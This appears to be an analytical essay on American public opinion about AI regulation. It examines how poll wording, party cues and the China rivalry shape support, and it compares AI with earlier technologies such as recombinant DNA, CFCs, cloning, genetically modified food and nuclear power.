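| Agree or disagree, with no objection mentioned | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% |
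| Agree or disagree, with no objection mentioned | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% |
| Choice between two approaches | Mandatory safeguards, against no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Choice between two approaches | Required government review, against voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Support or oppose, after a case for and a case against | A law requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
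| Support or oppose, after a case for and a case against | Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Support or oppose, after a case for and a case against | Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% |

Support was highest on questions that invited agreement and mentioned no drawback. The off-switch question, for instance, did not specify who would control the switch or what it would cost.

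The AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says most of the policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. That is a fair description of the last three rows of the table, where respondents read a critic's case, but not of the choice between safeguards and no regulation. The description of safeguards mentioned preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the description of no regulation mentioned only that users would be responsible for illegal activity. It left out faster innovation and competition with China, the usual reasons for opposing regulation.

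Even so, the result limits how many people can have been guessing. If people who guess split evenly between two options, half of them choose the less popular one. Since 8% chose no regulation, at most 16% of respondents could have been guessing. For national security testing, which 23% opposed, the limit is 46%. But people without an opinion may not split evenly, and may pick whichever option sounds more responsible.

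Respondents' answers also depended on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, but 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with them. Many people who choose a ban in a poll therefore seem to want some rules and choose the ban when nothing milder is available.

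Pollsters with no stake in the issue get similar figures when they ask plainly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said there was "too little" regulation and 26% "about the right amount", in answer to a question that named no danger. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports an academic poll in which 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. So the institute's figures of 55% to 71%, from the questions that gave both sides' arguments, are about what other pollsters find, and its figures above 80% depend a good deal on how the questions were worded.

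### Hearing the case against

For *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo surveyed large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States between April and August 2024. They asked about rules on data privacy, misinformation, security, the replacement of workers and discrimination, and tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to control it without the government. All three kinds of argument could change support in most of the countries. On most subjects, mentioning the costs of regulation lowered support more than the other arguments changed it.

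One possible reason is that by 2024 people had been hearing about AI's risks for more than a year but much less about the possible downsides of regulation, so those downsides were new to them. If so, a well-funded campaign against a particular bill could reduce support for it, at least until the other side replied.

For *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias interviewed 65 officials and AI experts in the European Union and the United States, then tested the effect of naming particular risks by randomly assigning 1,310 people to read about disinformation, job loss or children's online safety. Reading about disinformation or children's safety influenced conservatives' views of regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more, so their views had less room to shift. The experiment included no arguments against regulation, so it shows which worries can widen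 support but not whether support holds up against such arguments.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives people a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking whether they support a policy. Experts on each side review these materials. In the program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered a rule that AI used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, must pass a test before anyone can use it. They rated five arguments for the rule and five against it, which alternated.

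Between 77% and 84% of adults found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. The most persuasive objection, which 69% found convincing, was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. At the end, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it, so at least 48% of adults found that objection convincing and still supported the rule. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the rule 6 or more, so at least 9% of adults favoured it but found it tolerable at best.

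The Maryland results do not contradict Gallego and Kuo's. Everyone in the Maryland survey received the briefing before answering, so the survey can't show whether hearing about costs reduced support. It shows only that a large majority supported the rule after hearing both sides. The briefing may also have favored the rule slightly. Two of the arguments for it described specific scandals, one in which software wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud and one in which insurers' software wrongly denied people medical treatment. The arguments against it were all general.

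The Program for Public Consultation repeated several of its questions over three years. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for the first two years, and *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives those for the third, from 2,509 adults surveyed in February 2026.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
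|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must pass a test before it makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Government may audit such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% | 77% | 73% |
| Public deepfakes must carry a label | 83% | 80% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 81% | 74% | 79% | 82% | 81% |

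Support barely moved, though AI changed a great deal over those years. In the summer of 2026 the program also surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and support for the testing rule was between 71% and 85% in all of them. Independents were less sure, with 63% in favour of the rule in 2025, and nearly half of them said they had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Support was weaker among people who paid less attention, as Converse would have expected.

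### When China may pull ahead

Opponents of AI rules in Washington often argue that strict rules would let China take the lead. When pollsters include that argument, a majority usually still supports regulation but may no longer support a slowdown. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 80% of voters preferred careful development and 20% preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Careful development was an easy choice because the question didn't present it as meaning that the US would lose its lead.

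*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research survey that asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules. Support was weaker among Republicans, though more of them favored the rules than opposed them. Opinion was more divided in a September Politico poll that asked about slowing down. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that the same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.

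International agreements also lose support when a question mentions China, though by less than the 22-point gap between two polls. In the Maryland survey of 2026, 77% favoured a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, which included opponents' warning that China would carry on without restrictions, 55% favoured shared safety standards and 26% were opposed. The institute also let people say they were not sure, and 19% did. Among those who gave an opinion, support was 68%, so the "not sure" option accounts for more than half of the gap.

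Worry about China can also increase support for some rules. In the institute's poll, 70% favoured making AI companies protect their models from foreign governments, and 64% favoured limits on sharing AI technology with China and other adversaries, including 72% of Republicans. Promoting innovation for its own sake has less appeal. In the six-country survey described in AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), citizens were much less enthusiastic than their governments about easing the rules.

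### How party signals work

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller offered a different explanation of unstable answers. He thought most people have several half-formed and conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer a pollster with whichever comes to mind first. A question that mentions bioweapons brings up a different thought from one that mentions China, so a person's answers can vary and still reflect real thoughts.

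Zaller believed that many of these thoughts come from politicians and commentators. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about which side of an issue is theirs. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to notice these cues and to reject those from the other party. Attentive voters in both parties move the same way when their leaders agree and split when their leaders split. His main example was the Vietnam War, which well-informed liberals and conservatives both supported in its early years. Once leading liberals turned against the war, well-informed liberals did too.

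Party cues on AI were missing for a long time. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Neither party was identified with the issue, so sponsors could present a bill in whichever terms drew the least opposition, such as insurance pricing. Agreement became harder to reach as lobbyists organised, legislators attached AI to subjects the parties already fought over, and stricter proposals replaced mild ones. The survey's response rate was about 2%, but the case studies support the same conclusions.

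*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that support for government regulation among Republican local officials rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. After Donald Trump won the presidency, opinions of AI began to divide by party. In a daily tracking survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republicans' support for developing AI exceeded Democrats' from December 2024, the month after the election. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties' supporters rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but that by 2026 Republicans' opinions had improved and Democrats' had become much worse.

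### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

How much the parties differ on regulation depends on the question. The Maryland and AI Policy Institute polls found small gaps on specific safety rules, while Navigator's October poll found a larger gap on whether to have more regulation in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was to be the world's leader in AI, and Tech Brew (2025) reports on an earlier Pew question about trust in the United States to regulate AI.

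| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a law requiring safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Want an off switch for the most powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 56% | 17 |
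| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively (Tech Brew) | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Think it important to be the AI leader (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The largest gap is on a question about the government's record, which many respondents take as a question about Trump. A Republican who wants safety tests may hesitate to say that a Republican administration has done too little. The other large gaps concern the race for leadership, trust in the regulator and the strictest measure. In May, Fox News (2026) also found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

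The AI Policy Institute's report calls the differences between the parties negligible and says the widest gap in its study was 11 points, on export controls. But its published results include a 17-point gap on the temporary ban and a 15-point gap on banning local data centres when the alternative is to allow them with AI rules.

### Putting a leader's name on the question

Most Republicans do not seem to have received a clear cue from Trump. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's work as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were not sure. Among Republicans, 73% said their own priority was safety and 18% said innovation, but 42% thought Trump's priority was innovation and 28% thought it was safety. So at least 15% of Republicans put safety first while believing that Trump put innovation first.

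Republican leaders have also sent conflicting signals about AI, and Republicans who follow politics closely may hear both. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) showed voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. One came from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who wanted to clear away red tape for AI companies. Another came from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, who said that AI works against the working man. Among these voters, 44% agreed with Hawley's statement and 35% with Sacks's, while another 44% neither agreed nor disagreed with Sacks's.

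The clearest test of party signals would be to tell a random half of Republicans that Trump opposes a particular AI rule, then compare their support for it with the other half's. The nearest experiments, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), instead told some Americans that Democratic candidates had used AI to deceive voters and others that Republican candidates had. Neither party became significantly less popular, even among its opponents, but learning about such deception increased support for strict regulation. In one sample of 1,477 people, who on average liked the Republicans far more than the Democrats, 41% wanted to stop the development of powerful AI immediately. A party's misuse of AI thus seems to turn people against the technology more than against the party.

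Comparisons between parties' supporters give weaker evidence about cues. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats favoured AI systems moderating their own output more than other people did, and attributes this to signals from party leaders. But the parties had already fought over moderation on social media, and people may have chosen a party partly because of their views on moderation.

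A party's signal against AI rules may also sway voters less than most party signals do, because voters can easily suspect that companies paid for it. In *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, Robison found in three survey experiments that people followed their party's position significantly less when they learned that the party had adopted it because of lobbyists and donors. Such suspicion is already common about AI, since far more of Verasight's respondents thought the industry's own proposals were meant to benefit companies than thought they were meant to protect the public.

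Voters have not settled on which party to follow either. In mid-September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on who would handle AI better. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage. By the end of the month, they led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In an Associated Press-NORC poll at about the same time, 39% trusted neither party. Part of the disagreement probably comes from people with no view who name a party because the pollster offered them two.

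### Which demands are firm

Requiring companies to test AI systems is the firmest demand, because majorities in both parties support it in every format, including after they hear objections that they find convincing. Support for disclosure is nearly as firm. In the Maryland survey of 2025, 74% favoured making companies tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes important decisions, although a majority found the objection about companies' privacy convincing. Support for human control of weapons has also held up against objections, since 74% backed a treaty against autonomous weapons after hearing that they could spare civilians and that a ban could help America's enemies. Pollsters have not yet tested support for the off switch against a comparable objection, so it will probably never exceed the 86% already recorded.

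Support is softer for measures that would slow development, ban more powerful systems or tie the United States to other countries. Majorities for these measures can shrink a lot when a question offers a milder alternative or mentions China, and Republicans are more likely to drop their support. General support for "more regulation" falls somewhere in between. It holds in both parties, but the party gap is largest when the question invites a judgment of the government in office, and it is weak evidence of which rules people would still defend after hearing the trade-offs.

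## When earlier technologies were regulated without a disaster

Even with firm support, a legislature might not pass a testing rule before something goes wrong. Earlier technologies give some idea of the odds, because several alarmed people before visibly hurting anyone. Governments sometimes acted at that stage, but mostly when what they restricted was small, new or easy to replace.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

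In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg about Berg's plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared that the experiment might spread cancer. Berg postponed the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the worry spread as biologists got better at making recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee that Berg led asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and all but four or five voted for a statement that let work resume under safeguards, except for the most hazardous experiments.

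The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the committee's appeal. Nobody had fallen ill from the research. The guidelines were not law, but scientists who ignored them could lose NIH funding, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The NIH relaxed them in January 1979, after experiments with the gut bacterium had done no harm.

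The public joined the argument late. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers had paid little attention to the subject before Asilomar and then printed scare headlines. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and several of its own biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had often fought the university, learned of the plan from a local newspaper. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council also set up a review board of residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse. After hearing both sides, the board recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's, and the council made those rules law in 1977.

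Cambridge Day (2026) gives two reasons for the residents' suspicion. The Vietnam War, Watergate and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, had damaged trust in institutions. Residents also took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission that the work was dangerous.

The rules seriously hampered a few scientists. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained of experiments that the NIH allowed and Cambridge forbade. Harvard biologists had to borrow lab space elsewhere, and one did crucial work at Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. Companies later found the rules useful. In 1980, an executive at the biotechnology firm Biogen preferred Cambridge for its American site because the city had already been through its fight over regulation. Residents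 of neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, drove away another firm. But in California, companies tended to choose towns that left them alone.

Congress considered at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979 and passed none of them. Harvard was among those lobbying. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university wanted federal control of the standards, largely because of its trouble with Cambridge. AI companies that would rather face one federal rule than many state ones are in a similar position.

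Most Americans went on supporting strict rules after the scare over genetic engineering had passed. In a survey of 1,273 adults for the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Future of Biotechnology* (1987), 82% wanted the research to continue, and 77% agreed that genetically altered cells and microbes were dangerous enough to make strict regulation necessary. But 55% also agreed that people had greatly exaggerated the risks, so at least 32% agreed with both statements. Some of them probably agreed with whatever the interviewer read out, while others may have thought the danger was overstated but still serious. Support for strict rules could thus stay high for a decade without an accident and without Congress passing a new law on the research.

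### Spray cans and refrigerators

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were the gases in many spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs. Molina and Rowland warned that a 10% loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a ban on CFC sprays. The warning soon reached a popular television comedy, in which a character refuses to have children partly because of his wife's hairspray.

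The first restrictions came within about a year of the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of spray cans, gave up CFCs and that Oregon banned CFC sprays. A federal ban on most of them began to take effect in October 1978, a little over four years after the theory appeared. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, denied that there was a problem, and *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy* (1997) describes how it paid for research on the theory through its trade association. But shoppers lost almost nothing, because manufacturers could use other propellants and pump sprays and roll-ons were available.

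The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, for which CFCs had no ready substitute. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was 60% below its earlier level for part of each year. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC emissions by 1999, according to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*. American officials had banned CFCs in one product based on a theory, but limits on other products came only after scientists had seen the damage. This is good evidence that how hard something is to give up affects how long governments wait.

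The 1987 Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence of public demand than consumers' choices about spray cans. Consumers could punish a spray-can company by buying a roll-on deodorant, but most of them had no part in the treaty. Dialogue Earth disputes the usual story, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action and governments responded. By 1987 chemical companies had also resumed work on substitutes, so the ozone hole was not the only change since the 1970s.

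### Nine in ten against human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists introduced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult animal's cell. Nobody had cloned a human being, but CNN/Time's *America* (1997) reports that 93% of Americans thought doing so was a bad idea and 69% found the possibility frightening. Gallup found that 88% thought it morally wrong. In recent polls, no AI proposal has much more support than this opposition had.

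*International response to Dolly* reports that senators introduced a bill within days of the news about Dolly, that a campaign group organised 400 religious and health organisations to press for bans, and that at least 13 states had drafted bills by August. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and proposed a law, but Congress never passed a ban. Almost everyone opposed the birth of a cloned baby, but legislators could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for stem cells, which researchers wanted to do. Public support for a ban was also weaker than moral disapproval of cloning suggested. In NBC News/WSJ's *America* (1998), 58% favoured an outright ban and 36% opposed one.

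Other countries found it easier to ban human cloning. Nineteen European states signed a treaty against it in January 1998, and by 2017 more than 40 countries had formal bans, according to the Pew Research Center. Several, including Germany and Britain, had restricted research on embryos before Dolly the sheep was born. Hardly anyone lost anything from these bans, since no company was selling human cloning.

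Congress did act early on a related technique. In December 2015 President Obama signed a spending bill that stopped regulators from considering treatments that would alter genes a child could inherit. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) criticizes the provision for cutting short a national conversation about the science. The provision was a few lines in a bill that Congress had to pass, so its supporters did not need a separate vote. Republican leaders twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI the same way.

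### The same food in Europe and America

Genetically modified food is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Europeans and Americans faced the same products and neither had evidence that the products had made anyone ill. By 1998, modified seed accounted for 30–35% of American soybeans and a quarter of the maize, according to Teel in *Regulating Genetically Modified Products and Processes*, and about 60% of packaged supermarket food contained modified ingredients, which most shoppers had been eating without knowing.

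European environmental and consumer groups warned about genetically modified food when modified soybeans arrived from the United States in late 1996. In a European Union survey in 2001, about seven in ten people said they did not want such food. The EU required labels from 1997 and approved no new modified crops for about six years from 1998, while it wrote stricter rules on testing, labelling and tracing. American maize growers lost most of their European sales, and the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003. European shoppers gave up very little, because they could still buy ordinary maize and soya at about the same price.

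Part of the explanation is a scandal over beef that had nothing to do with genetic engineering. British officials had spent years assuring people that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, posed no danger to them. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably killed several young people. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that this damaged Europeans' trust in science as a whole, so official assurances about genetically modified food counted for less. If so, distrust can carry over from one product to another, as some people think it has from social media to AI.

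The other part of the explanation is that Europe had less money at stake. Diahanna Lynch and David Vogel, whose comparison Just Food summarises, also thought that BSE had created a political opportunity for regulation, but they pointed out that Europe's biotechnology industry was much smaller. It had about 485 companies with revenue of $3.1 billion, while the United States had 1,300 with $18.6 billion. European politicians were therefore restricting mainly foreign companies. Because the United States had both a larger industry and no BSE scandal, the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

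Americans did not positively approve of genetically modified food. In a 2001 ABC News poll, 93% wanted the government to require labels on it. Congress did not require disclosure until 2016, when it overrode a stricter law that Vermont had already passed. For 15 years, nearly everyone wanted a cheap and simple rule, but few people based their votes on it, and the industry preferred not to have it.

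### Rules that came after harm

The American drug law of 1962 is the usual example of a law made possible by a disaster. The sedative thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept it off the American market, although about 20,000 American patients received it in trials. The FDA linked the drug to birth defects in 17 American babies. Most of the victims were in other countries, which suggests that a major AI incident abroad could also lead Congress to act.

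The bill predated the thalidomide disaster. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, at first about prices. After a newspaper story in July 1962 made the FDA's Frances Kelsey famous, Kefauver revived his bill with new safety provisions. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, according to the FDA. The disaster also changed the bill, which lost its price controls, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* (2012) notes. The new law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, and economists have argued ever since about how many useful medicines this delayed.

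Some of the strictest rules on nuclear power came before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15 by two to one. It would have forced existing nuclear plants to cut their output and eventually close unless the legal cap on accident damages was lifted and the legislature declared the plants safe by a two-thirds vote. Three engineers had resigned from General Electric that February to campaign for it. Utilities and manufacturers had $7 million to oppose the measure, while its supporters had $1 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). The power company PG&E, which had campaigned against the measure, concluded that voters thought it too drastic and feared higher costs and lost jobs.

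A week before the vote, however, the legislature had passed three milder laws. One barred new plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. It exempted plants that were already running or largely built, so nobody lost any electricity. The Environmental Law Reporter suggested that these laws may have persuaded undecided voters that they could safely reject the harsher measure. The laws soon constrained utilities that wanted to expand. Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans* reports that in 1978 a legislative committee voted nine to four against exempting a large plant in the desert. PG&E challenged the waste law up to the Supreme Court and lost, and the law is still in force, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026).

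The Three Mile Island accident changed opinion less than people often assume. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls from the months after it. Supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident, one point just afterwards, and 12 points in January 1980. Most Americans had already turned against having a plant in their own community by October 1978, when 56% were opposed and 35% were in favour. Answers depended on wording as much as they do for AI. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, but at most 26% would have opposed new licences if the government insisted on better standards.

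Researchers disagree about how much the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl changed public opinion on nuclear power. An article in Physics and Society (2001) says that it turned an ambivalent American public against the technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* quotes an analysis according to which Chernobyl had little effect, and opposition had already grown in the early 1980s as the superpowers put more nuclear weapons in Europe. American utilities ordered no new plants in the years after Three Mile Island, but they had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because of rising costs.

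### Nanotechnology and the public that did not notice

Warnings about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few millionths of a millimetre across, did not create much public demand for regulation. Critics said tiny machines could copy themselves until they had consumed everything. A campaign group called for a moratorium in 2003, and scientists worried about what very small particles might do in the lungs. The public hardly noticed. *Nanotechnology and synthetic biology* (2009), which describes a poll of 1,001 American adults, says the public was almost completely unaware of the science. The rules that did pass were narrow, such as one in Berkeley, California, that made companies report their use of nanoparticles, and European labelling rules for cosmetics.

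In earlier polls, the few people who knew about nanotechnology were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that support would grow as more people learned about it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with about 1,850 people. They asked participants about their values, mainly whether they preferred hierarchy or equality and whether they thought individuals or the community should look after people's welfare. One group read balanced information about nanotechnology's risks and benefits, and the other read none.

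The information divided people instead of reassuring them. Compared with the uninformed group, readers who valued individualism and hierarchy came to see mostly benefits, while those who valued equality and community came to see mostly risks. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people in the earlier polls who already liked technology had been more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it, and that knowledge had not caused their approval.

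People who have heard of a technology can view it more favorably than those who have not, even if hearing about it changes nobody's opinion. Suppose half the population likes technology, and 80% of them would judge nanotechnology beneficial, compared with 40% of everyone else, whether or not they have heard of it. If 40% of those who like technology have heard of nanotechnology, but only 10% of the others have, then 72% of the people who have heard of it will judge it beneficial, compared with 56% of those who have not.

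For AI, the experiment suggests that people's first impressions of an unfamiliar danger depend on their values, and that learning more does not necessarily lead them to agree. Public opinion on AI differs in that people who know more about it tend to want more regulation. AI is also past the stage that Kahan and colleagues studied, because most people have used it or know someone who has, and political parties and companies have spent years attaching meanings to it.

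### What the early rules had in common

The cases differ in how much people dreaded the technology, whether people they trusted objected to it, what a rule would take away, and whether a recent scandal had damaged trust. The entries below are judgements based on the histories, not measurements.

| Case | Dread | Main objectors | What a rule would take away | Recent scandal | Rule before visible harm |
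|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | High | Biologists in the field | Some experiments | Watergate, Tuskegee | Funding conditions and local laws |
| CFC sprays, US | Moderate | Chemists | Very little | None closely related | Federal ban |
| Human cloning, US | High | Churches, some scientists | Some embryo research | None closely related | Limits on federal money |
| Modified food, Europe | High | Environmental and consumer groups | Very little | BSE | Labels and a halt to approvals |
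| Modified food, US | Low | Smaller campaign groups | Crops already in wide use | None closely related | No special law |
| Nuclear power, California | High | Engineers, environmental groups | Future plants only | Watergate | State law |
| Nanotechnology, US | Low | Campaign groups, some scientists | Little | None closely related | One city's reporting rule |

Trusted objectors seem to help bring about regulation, but they were not enough for nanotechnology. A scandal elsewhere may also help, though the United States banned CFC sprays without one. The clearest pattern is that governments regulated more readily when doing so took little away from people. Every binding national or state ban in the table left most people with what they already had, and the American authorities did least about modified food, which farmers were already growing on a large scale. Even so, American legislators could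 have banned the birth of cloned babies while taking almost nothing away from people, but a dispute over embryos stopped them.

Seven cases cannot establish much about four conditions, several of which tend to occur together. Historians also remember alarms that led to action and forget most of those that didn't, so the real rate of early regulation is probably lower than in the table. The cases do show that regulation can happen without a disaster, and that governments can fail to act on overwhelming public support, as the United States did with cloning bans and food labels.

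### How AI compares

AI meets the condition of dread, at least for systems more powerful than today's. It also has well-known objectors from inside the field. The biologists on Berg's committee gave up their own experiments, and residents of Cambridge read this as proof that the danger was real. Many of the executives who have warned about AI, however, have kept building it. A voter could reasonably treat a warning as weaker evidence, or as advertising, when the speaker gives up nothing.

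AI also follows scandals in the same industry, such as the one in 2018 over Facebook's failure to protect the data of tens of millions of users. These scandals are more closely connected to AI than BSE was to modified maize, because some of the same companies are involved.

The comparison with recombinant DNA and human cloning fails mainly because restricting AI would affect far more people and businesses. In 1974 a few hundred scientists used recombinant DNA, and no human had been cloned. More than a billion people use AI, many of them at work, and some of the world's most valuable companies depend on its growth. In this respect AI is closest to genetically modified food in the United States, which was in most supermarkets before there was much debate about it. The government also had leverage over the biologists that it lacks over AI companies, because it funded most of their research.

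Europe has nonetheless regulated AI before a disaster. The EU's AI Act was proposed in 2021 and came into force in August 2024. As with modified food, the leading companies were mostly American, so European politicians who supported the law put fewer local jobs at risk than American politicians would have. The American states and towns that restrict data centres are in a similar position to Cambridge, whose council could regulate a technology by regulating the building that housed it.

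Rules on future AI systems might still require the public to give up little. Californians kept the nuclear plants they had in 1976, and Americans kept their refrigerators in 1978. A law that required tests only for models more powerful than any now on sale would let people keep the chatbots they already use. The polls fit this pattern. Support is firm for testing and softer for bans and slowdowns, much as Californians accepted conditions on new plants but refused to risk losing existing ones.

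The exemption would not last as long for AI, however. A nuclear plant runs for decades, but companies replace their leading models within months, and users soon rely on the new ones. Each year without a rule, more systems that once seemed to belong to the future come into use, and people would have to give them up under a later rule.

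## What this means for safety advocates and the timing of policy

If AI rules burden users more the later they come, safety advocates, who want laws that keep powerful AI systems from causing a catastrophe, have reason to hurry. They disagree about which strategy to use. Some want to make voters care more now. Others want to have bills, experts and allies ready for when an incident forces politicians to act. Still others would use the existing majority support for regulation, working through state legislatures, regulators and elections without trying to alarm anyone. Advocates can combine these strategies, but success with one can make another harder.

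### Making voters care now

Most people already say they want AI regulated, so the main task for advocates is to make the issue matter more when people vote. One way is to connect AI with something voters already put first, and Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* suggests prices. It cites a survey in which 81% of economists expected AI to add to inflation over the coming year, because companies that build data centres compete with everyone else for memory chips, electricity and construction workers. If voters blame AI for the cost of living, AI could affect how they vote even if they don't rank it among the country's problems.

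Familiar harms do affect how people vote. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026 voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states.

But people worried about familiar harms may turn to familiar remedies such as blocking data centres, which does nothing to test AI models. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Moratoria would slow careful and careless companies alike, and some would build abroad. Advocates who mainly want AI development to slow down might accept that trade-off. But politicians could easily end the opposition to data centres by making AI companies pay for their own power lines.

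Direct warnings of catastrophe steer people towards the rules that safety advocates want, and do not seem to distract them from present harms. AI rose on Americans' lists of priorities after company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, though the election campaign under way at the time may also have contributed. Some of the audience grew tired of the warnings. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October people in Washington were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability.

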